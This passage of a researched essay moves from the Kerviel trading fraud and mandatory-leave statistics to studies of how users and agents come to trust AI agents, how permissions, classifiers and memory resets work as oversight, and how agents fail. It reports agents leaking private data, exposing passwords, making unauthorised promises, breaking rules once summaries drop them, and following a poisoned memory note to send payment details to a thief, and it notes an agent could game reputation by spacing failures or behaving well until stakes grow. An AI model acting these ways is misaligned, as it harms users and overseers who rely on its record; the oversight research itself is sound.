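He also had to hide his profits. On 1 March 2007, for example, he pretended to have bought 2,266,500 shares at €63 and sold the same number at €53, which created a false loss of €22.7 million. The inspectors found 115 such pairs of fake trades. To hide profits for shorter periods, he used accounting adjustments that the bank checked only at the end of the month. When colleagues asked about irregularities, he lied, and seven times he backed up his answers with forged emails.

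An absence without computer access would have stopped Kerviel from cancelling trades and answering questions. Two weeks might still not have been long enough to expose him if all the fictitious trades had start dates later than that. The Federal Reserve's rule on pending transactions is meant to solve this problem. Kerviel's trading assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors saw signs of collusion, but they had not been able to question the assistant and left the matter to the courts. Whether or not the assistant knew that the trades were false, he could have kept entering them while Kerviel was away unless the bank had forbidden it.

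The manager two levels above Kerviel formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take leave four times, in February and November 2007 and in his annual appraisals for 2006 and 2007. Kerviel repeatedly mentioned his father's death, the manager accepted this as an explanation, and nothing changed. The inspectors treated the missed holidays as a lesser warning sign than others his managers had ignored, such as unusually large cash flows and questions from the Eurex futures exchange. The fraud came to light through a check on how much capital the bank needed to hold in case its trading partners defaulted.

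Kerviel benefited when his direct manager resigned in January 2007 and the bank left the post empty until April. In March, Kerviel himself approved the earnings figures for his main trading account. By the end of that month he had built up a hidden position of €5.5 billion.

The new manager could look at the work afresh but had no specific knowledge of trading. The inspectors believed the database of his traders' deals would have revealed the fraud, but he did not consult it. He told the inspectors he had trusted his traders to answer questions. A substitute on a two-week assignment could easily have done the same.

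According to Mediapart, the Versailles appeal court later found that the loss could not have grown so large without the bank's flawed controls. The inspectors had identified several missing checks, including reviews of cancelled trades and of trades with distant start dates. Such reviews could have caught Kerviel while he was at his desk. After the fraud, the inspectors used holiday-taking as one of their warning signs when they checked the bank's other traders for similar schemes, and they found none.

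### Refusing a holiday as a warning sign

Both traders' superiors had an innocent explanation for the traders' behaviour, and in most offices such an explanation would be right. The ACFE puts the median loss in 2026 at $250,000 where the perpetrator had refused to take vacations, compared with $104,000 for all cases. These frauds lasted a median of at least 18 months, compared with 12 months overall. But a long fraud gives colleagues more time to notice missed holidays, and investigators already know who the thief was when they look back for them.

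The survey covers only people whom investigators had identified as fraudsters, so it cannot show how many honest people refuse holidays. Suppose one employee in 200 is stealing, and 8% of thieves and 2% of honest employees refuse to take leave. Then only about 2% of those who refuse are thieves, and a manager who investigated each refusal would mostly be investigating honest employees. Requiring everyone to take leave avoids this, because nobody has to suspect anyone, and an employee who wants to stay has to ask for a waiver.

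### What the fraud surveys found

The ACFE asked survey respondents whether the organisation had job rotation or mandatory vacation when the fraud occurred. The following figures come from its *Occupational Fraud 2024* and the 2026 edition.

| | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the survey | 1,921 | 2,402 |
| Organisations with rotation or mandatory leave | 23% | 27% |
| Median loss with it | $115,000 | $65,000 |
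| Median loss without it | $150,000 | $128,000 |
| Difference in loss | 23% | 49% |
| Median duration with it | 8 months | 8 months |
| Median duration without it | 16 months | 12 months |
| Difference in duration | 50% | 33% |

One would expect earlier detection if absences expose frauds that the perpetrator must keep covering up. But the survey treats rotation and leave as a single control. A bank that moves its staff every three years and one that sends them on holiday every summer both count as having it, so the figures cannot show which practice was associated with the smaller losses.

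The survey records how each fraud was first detected, and 43% of the 2026 cases began with a tip. It has no category for discovery by a substitute, so it also doesn't show how many frauds came to light because someone was away. If Baker's phone call led a colleague to alert the manager, the case would probably count as a tip.

The estimated reduction in losses doubled between the two editions, while the estimated reduction in duration shrank. In 2024 the combined control had the weakest association with losses of the 18 controls the ACFE studied, and in 2026 it had the fifth strongest. Estimates for other controls changed too. The loss reduction associated with whistleblower rewards fell from 24% to 7%, and the reduction associated with external audits of financial statements fell from 52% to 33%. It seems unlikely that so many controls changed in effectiveness within two years.

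The two editions also conflict over how rotation or leave might reduce losses. Dividing the median loss by the median duration gives a rough monthly loss. In 2024 it was about $14,400 with the control and $9,400 without it, so thieves at organisations with the control were caught sooner but stole faster. In 2026 it was about $8,100 with the control and $10,700 without it. Some instability is likely because individual losses vary so widely. In the 2026 survey, a quarter were $22,000 or less and another quarter were $600,000 or more.

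### Why the gap in losses may mislead

Undiscovered frauds do not appear in the data, which can make mandatory leave look better than it is. For example, an employer without mandatory leave might discover three frauds, of $100,000, $150,000 and $200,000, for a median loss of $150,000. At an otherwise identical employer with mandatory leave, substitutes also uncover frauds of $20,000 and $40,000 that would have stayed hidden, and the median falls to $100,000. Leave helped the second employer by exposing two more frauds, but the median fell by a third even though the thieves took the same amounts in both places.

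The bias can also go the other way. If mandatory leave deters people from small thefts, the remaining frauds will be larger on average, and the median loss will rise. Every organisation in the survey had suffered a fraud, so we can't tell how many thefts mandatory leave prevented. The ACFE also asked each respondent for the largest case they had investigated during the period, which leaves out many small ones.

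Organisations that require leave tend to have other controls too. In the 2026 survey, 32% of victim organisations with at least 100 employees had rotation or mandatory leave, compared with 8% of smaller ones. The larger organisations were also more likely to have hotlines (85% compared with 24%) and surprise audits (52% compared with 16%). Size alone probably does not explain the gap in losses, since the median loss was $126,000 at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and $123,000 at those with 10,000 or more. But the published comparison covers one control at a time, so an effect attributed to leave could be due to surprise audits.

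All 18 controls were associated with lower losses in 2026, by 37% on average. A code of conduct was associated with a 50% reduction, slightly more than rotation or leave. But a document that employees sign once seems unlikely to halve losses. More likely, organisations with a code differ in other ways from those without one, and the same may be true of organisations that require leave.

### Length of service and rank

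In the 2026 survey, median losses rose with length of service, from $50,000 in the first year to $200,000 after ten years. The medians in the 2024 edition ranged from $50,000 to $250,000, so this pattern is steadier across the two editions than the one for leave.

Rank may explain part of it. In 2026, frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with 8 for those by ordinary employees, and cost more than three times as much per month. An executive can approve larger payments from the first day, so part of this difference does not come from trust built up over the years.

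Differences in rank could in principle explain the whole tenure pattern. Suppose that, regardless of tenure, every ordinary employee who steals takes $50,000 and every executive who steals takes $475,000, which are the median losses for 2026. If executives make up none of the thieves in their first year of service but 35% of those with more than ten years, the average loss is $50,000 in the first group and about $199,000 in the second. The ACFE does not publish losses by length of service within each rank, so the real shares of executives could be quite different. But a bank that rotated its clerks because of the tenure figures might be restricting employees who are not the main source of large losses.

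### The missing causal evidence

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC justify mandatory leave by explaining how embezzlement works, but they cite no study that measures its effect. The ACFE reports only associations, so none of the three provides a causal estimate. The studies of loan officers in Argentina and India come closer to one, but they examine rotation, and those officers expected to hand over their clients permanently. Employees who will return in two weeks have less reason to report bad news before they leave.

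Drexler and Schoar studied loan officers' unplanned absences in Chile, which resemble mandatory leave more closely. They measured how borrowers fared while their loan officer was away, but only suspected that some officers had been hiding firms' troubles. There is no easy comparison for the Federal Reserve's guidance either, because the Fed sent it to all the banks it supervised at the same time.

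A large bank could run a better test by choosing each employee's leave dates at random, announcing them at short notice, and comparing how often irregularities surface in weeks when someone is away and in ordinary weeks. To learn whether leave also deters theft, it would have to introduce the rule in some branches before others and audit all of them equally closely. Otherwise, branches with substitutes could appear more dishonest only because more people were looking.

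## Measurements of how AI agents gain trust

The software that runs an AI agent can log every action a user approves, refuses or lets through without looking, so researchers can observe users relaxing their checks as it happens. Banks, by contrast, rarely record the day a supervisor stopped counting a clerk's drawer. Researchers have also run experiments in which AI agents decide how closely to check one another.

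### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In early 2026 its default settings made users approve each action, but they could switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40%.

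More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that, as users gain experience, they shift from approving each step in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Interrupting an agent is a weaker check than approving its actions, because a command may delete a database before the user can react. Many interruptions had little to do with catching harm. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input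 regardless of how much the user trusts the agent.

### Other reasons to stop approving

Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but it also gives the default settings as a possible explanation. Some new users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and only later learned how to turn it on, in which case their use of it rose without any change in their trust.

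The rise could also occur because users who don't approve automatically are more likely to quit. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 stop using the product and nobody else does, the share of automatic approvals rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. Anthropic's curve pools the sessions of all users at each level of experience, so this explanation remains possible. The most experienced users were certainly unusual, since reaching 750 sessions between mid-September and the study's publication in February required starting about five a day.

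This kind of selection requires lasting differences between users, and there is evidence for them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Some developers apparently delegate freely whatever the task. The survey does not show whether they also keep using agents for longer.

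*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, actions per instruction rose by about 9% for each step on a five-step scale of expertise, or roughly 41% from novice to expert. Novices also abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5 to 7% for other users. If some of those novices then stopped using the product, the remaining users would be more skilled on average.

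People may also stop checking because they are tired of it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less after it had performed reliably. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline instead of growing trust.

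Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people, and none of them had their own files at risk. The decline may reflect fatigue, but 50 harmless requests also give the agent a good record, so it is hard to separate fatigue from trust. The distinction matters because tired users need fewer requests, while overly trusting users need better evidence about the agent.

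Trust may surge early rather than grow gradually. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that people's appreciation and use of conversational AI rose sharply early on, and that later failures did little to lower their opinion of it. Those users were not approving commands on their own computers, so the result may not carry over to Claude Code, but it suggests that a user's first few sessions could matter more than the long record that follows.

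### What users come to trust

A new Claude Code session normally starts a fresh instance, so a user with 750 sessions has worked with hundreds of instances. Automatic approval still became more common, so these users had come to trust something other than one particular instance.

Users do not seem to have rebuilt their trust from scratch with each new model. Anthropic measured how long the agent worked before stopping in the longest 0.1% of turns, and this time rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth, as one would expect if people were learning to trust the product. If the time had depended only on the models' ability, it should have jumped with each release, and if users had judged each new model afresh, it might have dipped.

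The evidence is indirect. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, so the trend describes only a few very long turns. Users may have been setting harder tasks, and the product was improving. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

People give more mixed accounts of their own trust. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, from experience or by reputation. But two interviewees said they grew more willing as they gained experience with particular agents or models. If users like these noticed a change of model, they could lose some of that trust.

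Even users who notice an update may assume that the new version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people trusted a system as much or more after an update, whether or not it performed better. In the paper's own experiment, people corrected an agent that moved around a simple grid and then judged whether an updated version had improved. They recognised a change for the worse more often after watching both versions in a situation where they behaved very differently. An operator replacing a model could show users a similar comparison.

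An update can improve an agent overall and still make its users' old habits unsafe. An agent that handles invoices might go from 95% to 97% correct but begin to misread invoices in euros, which its user stopped checking months ago. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that ordinary training methods produce updates that conflict with users' experience, and proposed penalising new errors during retraining. In the reputation models described earlier, customers stay alert because they know a firm may have changed hands without their knowledge, but people who treat every update as an improvement have no such reason.

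### Permissions that outlast the instance

When a user allows Claude Code to run a project's tests without asking again, the software saves this rule in a settings file and applies it to future sessions in the same project, according to Anthropic's documentation. Claude Code itself, not the model, enforces the rule, so it stays in force when the model changes. The agent's notes to itself also persist, and according to the documentation, part of them loads at the start of every session. A new instance therefore starts with its predecessor's permissions and notes.

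These stored permissions can be very broad. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. Replacing the instance every hour would not change these permissions.

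An expiry date limits the permission itself. If permission to run tests expired after 30 days, whichever instance was working then would have to ask the user to decide again. In Claude Code, approval to edit files already expires when the session ends. Tomašev and colleagues propose going further by automatically cancelling an agent's permissions, and any it has passed on to others, when its reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious.

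Expiry does less to change habits, because a user can renew a permission without reading it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. If expiring permissions added 50 requests to a session, and users behaved like the paid testers, the chance of catching a dangerous command would fall from about 17% to 5%. Letting a few powerful permissions expire would be better than letting many trivial ones expire. The form of the request may also matter. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, although they may often have done so because they wanted a different approach, not because they saw a danger.

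Developers can also move checks from users, who tend to relax over time, to an automated system. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a classifier, a separate model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky ones, reviews actions instead of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. Auto mode also suspends a user's broadest permission rules while it is on, which temporarily withdraws some of the trust the user has already granted. Users could still come to rely too much on the classifier, and Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

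### When agents check one another

Trust between AI agents is easier to study because a researcher can decide exactly what the agents remember. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of four agents played a survival game. Three agents, A, B and C, ran the model under test. Chen scripted the fourth, D, and so controlled when it made mistakes.

Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team needs all four answers to form a password and escape. An agent can see which agents have endorsed an answer to another puzzle, but not the answer itself. In each round it can pass, pay one of its four coins to see a puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their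 remaining coins, and dead agents score nothing.

Some models check a lot regardless of their partners, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless baseline, in which the same model played without information from earlier games. In the main condition, agents carried a summary from game to game and D was always right. Chen counts the drop in checks from the baseline to the main condition as trust.

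| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory and a reliable D | With memory, after D failed in the first game | Score with a reliable D, in coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.86 |

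Four models cut their checks by about 60 to 85% when D was reliable, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. An Opus agent cited the team's perfect record over the previous games to explain its decision. But the counts include checks of all teammates, not only D. Based on the share of checks aimed at D, Opus's checks of D fell from about 1.2 to 0.2 per game, and its checks of the others fell from about 3.7 to 1.2. Most of the drop was therefore in checks of teammates running the same model.

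Sonnet checked as little after D had failed in the first game as when D had never failed, so part of its drop in checking may come from learning how the game usually goes. An early failure made a clear difference to how much GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus checked, which is better evidence that they were responding to D's record.

A memory reset removes accumulated trust only if it clears the memory of whoever is doing the trusting. In this game, the agents' trust lies in the summaries they carry forward, so clearing those summaries would return the agents to the baseline, which is the same model without summaries. Replacing D would presumably leave the others' notes about D in place, just as replacing an instance of Claude Code leaves its user's habits in place.

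### How the agents responded to failure

In another version, D was right for three games and then wrong in the next two. In the games where D was right, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game, compared with 1.3 in the version where D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2. The agents could only infer D's errors from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a volunteer.

The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% in the baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28%, up from 3%. The two Claude models kept spreading their checks over the whole team. If agents in a real system spread their checks this way, one faulty component could make all the others more expensive to use.

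Trust came back more slowly than it had formed, and most models did not return to their lowest level of checking within the 11 games. The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in the first two games, but 24% when D failed in the first and fifth. That was about the same as after one failure, even though the second failure was more recent. Chen suggests that two failures in a row fit a simple story about an unreliable partner, and that such a story stays in the summaries. If so, an agent could hide a poor record by spacing out its failures.

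### When checking pays

GPT-5.1 scored highest in all six of Chen's scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest. Flash checked constantly and rarely volunteered. In the scenarios where D sometimes failed, 99% of the deaths of Flash's agents happened in rounds when nobody volunteered. The order of the other models depended on how D behaved. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable. When D failed in the first two games, Pro's score fell from 3.79 to 1.92 coins, while Sonnet's fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

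Checking little seems to have mattered more to scores than reducing checks sharply from the baseline. GPT-5.4-mini formed little trust by Chen's measure, but it outscored both Claude models when D was reliable because it had never checked much.

The game's payoffs favour trust. An agent that has four coins left and doubts only D's answer can pay one coin to check it, then volunteer the right password and score 3. If it volunteers without checking, it scores 4 when D is right and nothing when D is wrong, an average of 4(1 − p), where p is the chance that D is wrong. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if p is above 25%. Even in the harshest scenario, D failed in at most three of 11 games, or 27%. With 100 coins at stake and the same price for a check, checking would be worthwhile whenever p was above 1%.

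D also had no motives, unlike the enemy in Sobel's model, who behaves well in order to be trusted with something larger, and the stake never grew. An agent that learned to stop checking D would have learned a habit that a thief could exploit by behaving well until the stake was large.

The samples were small, with 5 runs per model for the reliable partner and 10 for each pattern of failures. The fall in checking by the four larger models is too large to be explained by chance, but comparisons between models are much less certain. The main table marks the fall for GPT-5.4-mini as statistically significant, but the appendix lists it as not significant. Chen limits the conclusions to the six model versions tested, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

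### Authority that grows with the record

Rotation, term limits and expiry dates apply whether or not someone has behaved well. Graduated authority takes the opposite approach and gives an agent more freedom as its record improves. Tomašev and colleagues propose a version in which agents with little trust work under mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of each transaction, while those with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. This requires fewer checks and gives an agent that plans ahead, or its owner, a reason to protect a good reputation.

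The scheme's weakness, which Tomašev and colleagues raise themselves, is that an agent can build a reputation on easy tasks. Suppose an agent starts with a transaction cap of $100, and the cap doubles after every 20 tasks without a complaint. After 200 tasks worth $5 each, it has handled $1,000 in total and may now make a single transaction of $102,400. If only tasks worth at least half the current cap counted, it would have to handle more than $1 million in total to reach the same cap. Even then, its largest transaction would have been at most $51,200, half the new cap.

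Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single score with a set of signed credentials, each certifying a particular skill, such as translating legal documents. They also suggest judging agents on both their results and how they work, including whether they follow safety rules. Both changes would make easy tasks less useful for gaining authority elsewhere. Automatic cancellation after a sudden fall in reputation would help against an agent that deteriorates, but an agent that behaves well until it can steal would lose its reputation only after the theft.

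Many operators do not yet keep the records this would require. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. When asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of those who answered wanted agents whose actions were limited, visible or reversible. Limits and reversibility reduce how much the user can lose, so they protect the user even if the agent's good record is misleading.

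Graduated authority and expiring permissions can work together. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents with good reputations standing permissions for routine, reversible work, and keep task-by-task access for high-stakes work. An operator could also make the standing permissions expire, and renew them only if the agent had recently done comparable work well. The operator would have to record which model version did the work. Otherwise, a new model under the same product name would get a transaction cap based on its predecessor's record.

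## Experiments on AI memory and what a reset removes

An operator who renews an agent's permissions because of its good record assumes that the agent will keep behaving the same way. The model version may be the same, but an agent with persistent memory works from more stored text every week. Researchers have tested whether that text alone makes agents less safe. Their experiments also show how much of the problem an operator could remove by clearing the memory.

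### Four levels of reset

Clearing the context gives the operator a fresh instance but leaves every file in place. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing agents' memory, explains that programming agents leave behind patches, tool outputs and copies of files they have read, and that later sessions often reread them. The software loads some files automatically, such as a project's rules, but the new instance sees others only if it opens them. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), each new session began with the agent's general lessons in full but only a one-line summary of each past event.

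Compaction replaces the older part of an agent's context with a short summary. Agent software does this routinely in the middle of long tasks, to save space rather than for safety. The agent loses detail but keeps whatever the summary includes. The removed text can also influence the agent indirectly. *CliffCompaction* (2026) observes that an agent does each stretch of work with the previous summary in view, so the work carries traces of text that has since been removed. If a misleading email convinced an agent that a supplier was reliable, the agent may keep treating the supplier as reliable after the email is gone.

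Deleting persistent memory removes the agent's stored notes but not its ordinary work files or its credentials. An operator may want to delete only the harmful notes, which can be hard to find. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieved five notes before making a payment. The note that looked suspicious was harmless, and a routine-looking one led the agent to send the payment details to a thief. Finding the harmful note required neutralising each one in turn and rerunning the rest of the task. Waiting makes the search harder because, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues, errors can build up in a memory that an agent keeps revising.

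The operator can instead restore a saved copy of the agent from before the trouble began. This preserves older knowledge, but the operator has to know when the trouble began. Restoring the agent also doesn't undo changes outside it, such as those in payment systems, mailboxes and databases (*Safe to Resume?*, 2026). A restored agent has no memory of a payment it made after the copy was saved, so it may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents word their requests differently after a restore, so software that looks for exact duplicates may miss the second payment. Restoring can also bring back a permission that the operator has since revoked, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026). The survey found some way of undoing changes in only 27 of 435 works.

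### Fixed questions, growing memories

Suppose an AI office assistant at a medical practice stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's notes and includes some of her details in its reply. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such failures become more common as an agent's memory fills with ordinary tasks, without anyone trying to mislead it.

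The researchers ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations, such as leaking private information or making promises without authority, accumulated between January 2000 and August 2001, both for this agent and for one with no memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Counting failures over time therefore would not show whether memory caused them.

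Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore kept the test inputs fixed and changed only the memory. They cleared the agent's memory, refilled it by replaying the first 200 messages of a stream, and froze the result as a snapshot. They then gave the agent 40 test inputs without letting it store any of them. They repeated this with the first 400 messages, the first 600 and so on, using the same 40 inputs each time. As a baseline, the same model also answered each input with no memory.

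An answer counted as a memory-caused violation if it was unsafe, the answer given to the same input without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. Another AI model judged whether answers were safe. The violation rate q(ℓ) is the share of the 40 test inputs whose answers met all three conditions after ℓ messages.

The researchers tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. On the synthetic streams, q(ℓ) rose to about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that search the whole history for relevant items, while it stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, for a design that keeps only recent items. The Enron rates followed the same pattern but were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15.

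Keeping only recent items works like a small reset after every task, since each new item replaces an old one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resets, because the designs also differed in how much they summarised, and those that often retrieved summaries tended to have more violations. In one example, the agent had stored two emails, one promising an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other promising a different employee £25,000. Its summary gave a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

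To test whether violations rose because of the order of the messages rather than their number, the researchers shuffled the stream in blocks of 50 messages and then message by message. The upward trend persisted in both cases, although it weakened considerably for a design that arranges memories in a tree. This makes it less likely that the memory went bad at one particular moment. If it did not, an operator who restored an earlier copy would benefit mainly because the older memory was shorter.

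### Why the rates are not everyday error rates

Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose harmless requests as their main test inputs, selecting ones on which at least one memory design had failed in a pilot run. These requests were therefore unusually likely to cause failures. Failure rates on a random set of harmless requests were lower but showed the same upward trend.

The judge also overcounted violations. In 855 pairs of answers that a human annotator also checked, the judge flagged 161 memory-caused violations. The annotator agreed with 81 of them and found none that the judge had missed. The published rates are therefore upper limits, and a rate of 0.4 could mean a true rate of about 0.2. Agreement was lowest for the registrar, where the annotator confirmed 29% of the judge's findings.

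The researchers argue that the judge's mistakes raise the whole curve equally and so cannot create an upward trend, but their figures leave some room for doubt. The judge wrongly flagged 17% of the safe answers that agents gave with memory, but only 5% of those they gave without it. If the judge makes more mistakes when there is memory to misread, it may also make more as the amount of memory grows.

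A second experiment avoided this problem because it needed no judge. It used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on the user's own computer and keep their memory in plain text files. The researchers put unique strings into configuration files as passwords, then searched for them in the agents' answers, the files the agents wrote and their tool-use logs. The agents had 20 programming tasks. In a typical case, an agent had written itself a note on how to check that a service was running, and following the note without thinking would expose a password.

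The researchers kept the note the same and padded the rest of the memory with up to 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of unrelated, routine conversations with developers. In all seven combinations of model and platform, exposures became more common as the padding grew. The exposure rate rose fastest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and slowest for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.4, it levelled off at 0.10 (two of 20 tasks) on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 (six of 20) on SecLaw. None of the agents pointed out the danger.

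The researchers suggest that a long memory draws attention away from safety instructions, and that routine talk about configuration files makes handling passwords seem normal. They did not separate the two explanations. Either way, clearing the padding should reduce the exposures even if the risky note survives.

These results weaken the case for relying on an agent's long record. An agent can earn trust while its memory is short and become less reliable later, after its user has stopped checking its work. A memory reset may bring the agent closer to the condition in which it earned that trust.

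An operator could also withhold individual memories instead of deleting them all. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the memories an agent has retrieved before the agent answers. It caught 97% of the memory-caused violations in the medical stream and 98% in the registrar's, but it also raised many false alarms. When the monitor flags a problem, the software can leave out the suspect item or have the agent answer without any memory.

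### Personal preferences in unrelated work

Stored text can also change what an agent does without appearing in its answer. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's private habits affect the settings an agent chooses for professional tools. In one scenario, the agent remembers that its user likes to skim novels. When asked to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a quick validation of the data instead of a thorough one.

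The study used 105 scenarios in fields such as health care, finance and law. Each model made the same tool call with no memories, with neutral memories about the user's life, and with memories showing a trait such as impatience or thrift. Dabas and colleagues measured the share of the tool's critical settings that were worse than in the call made without memories. Across eight models, that share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with memories showing a trait.

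These scenarios are worst cases by design. A language model wrote them and revised them over four attempts to maximize drift in GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words, such as "quick", with the tool's settings. When the researchers removed this overlap by swapping in memories from other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

Real tools can be vulnerable too. An automated scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 10% for settings that matched such traits. The researchers then tried to produce drift in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools. They succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others.

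Deleting all the memories would remove this kind of drift, which the researchers define as a departure from what the same model does without them. Deleting only some of them might achieve little, since the researchers found that a small share of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect. But full deletion would also remove preferences that the user wants the agent to apply elsewhere.

### Summaries that drop the safety rules

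Removing text from an agent's context can also make the agent less safe, because some of that text sets limits on what it may do. In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) gives the example of an assistant whose memory contains a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. When a user asks it to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer, it refuses. After the assistant has done a lot of other work, the software summarises the context. The summary describes the task accurately but leaves out the rule, so when the user repeats the request, the assistant sends the contract.

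In each of Chen's nine tasks, an agent receives a rule, does a long series of harmless jobs and then is asked to do something that would break the rule. Five tasks used what Chen calls soft rules, which a model would have no reason to follow unless told to, such as a $100 spending limit. The other four used hard norms that models often respect without instructions, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A program checked each agent's final action, so the results did not depend on another model's evaluation.

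Seven models attempted each task three times under each condition, making 1,323 runs in total. No model broke the rule when it was fully visible. After one round of summarising, the models broke it 30% of the time. When they had never received the rule, they took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so summarising undid well over half of the rule's effect. Violation rates varied by model, from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

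The violations occurred when the summary omitted the rule. In tests with five of the models, including some in which Chen deliberately interfered with the summarising, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in a long, unshortened context, so length alone was not responsible. It broke the rule 60% of the time after a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

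GLM-5.1 had seemed immune only because it wrote good summaries. When Chen had models work from one another's summaries on the soft rules, the violation rate depended mostly on which model had written the summary:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the contrast between the GLM row and the other two is large.

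After summarising, violations rose by 50 percentage points for soft rules and by 6 for hard norms. Training has put much of the caution behind the hard norms into the model's weights, which summarising does not change. A company's own rules may exist only in the context, so an agent that still refuses to disclose private data after a summary may no longer have its spending limit in context.

Violations rose with repeated summarising, reaching 78% after four rounds. Chen had deliberately kept the summaries short, and raising the limit from 15 words to 300 reduced violations from 28% to 7%.

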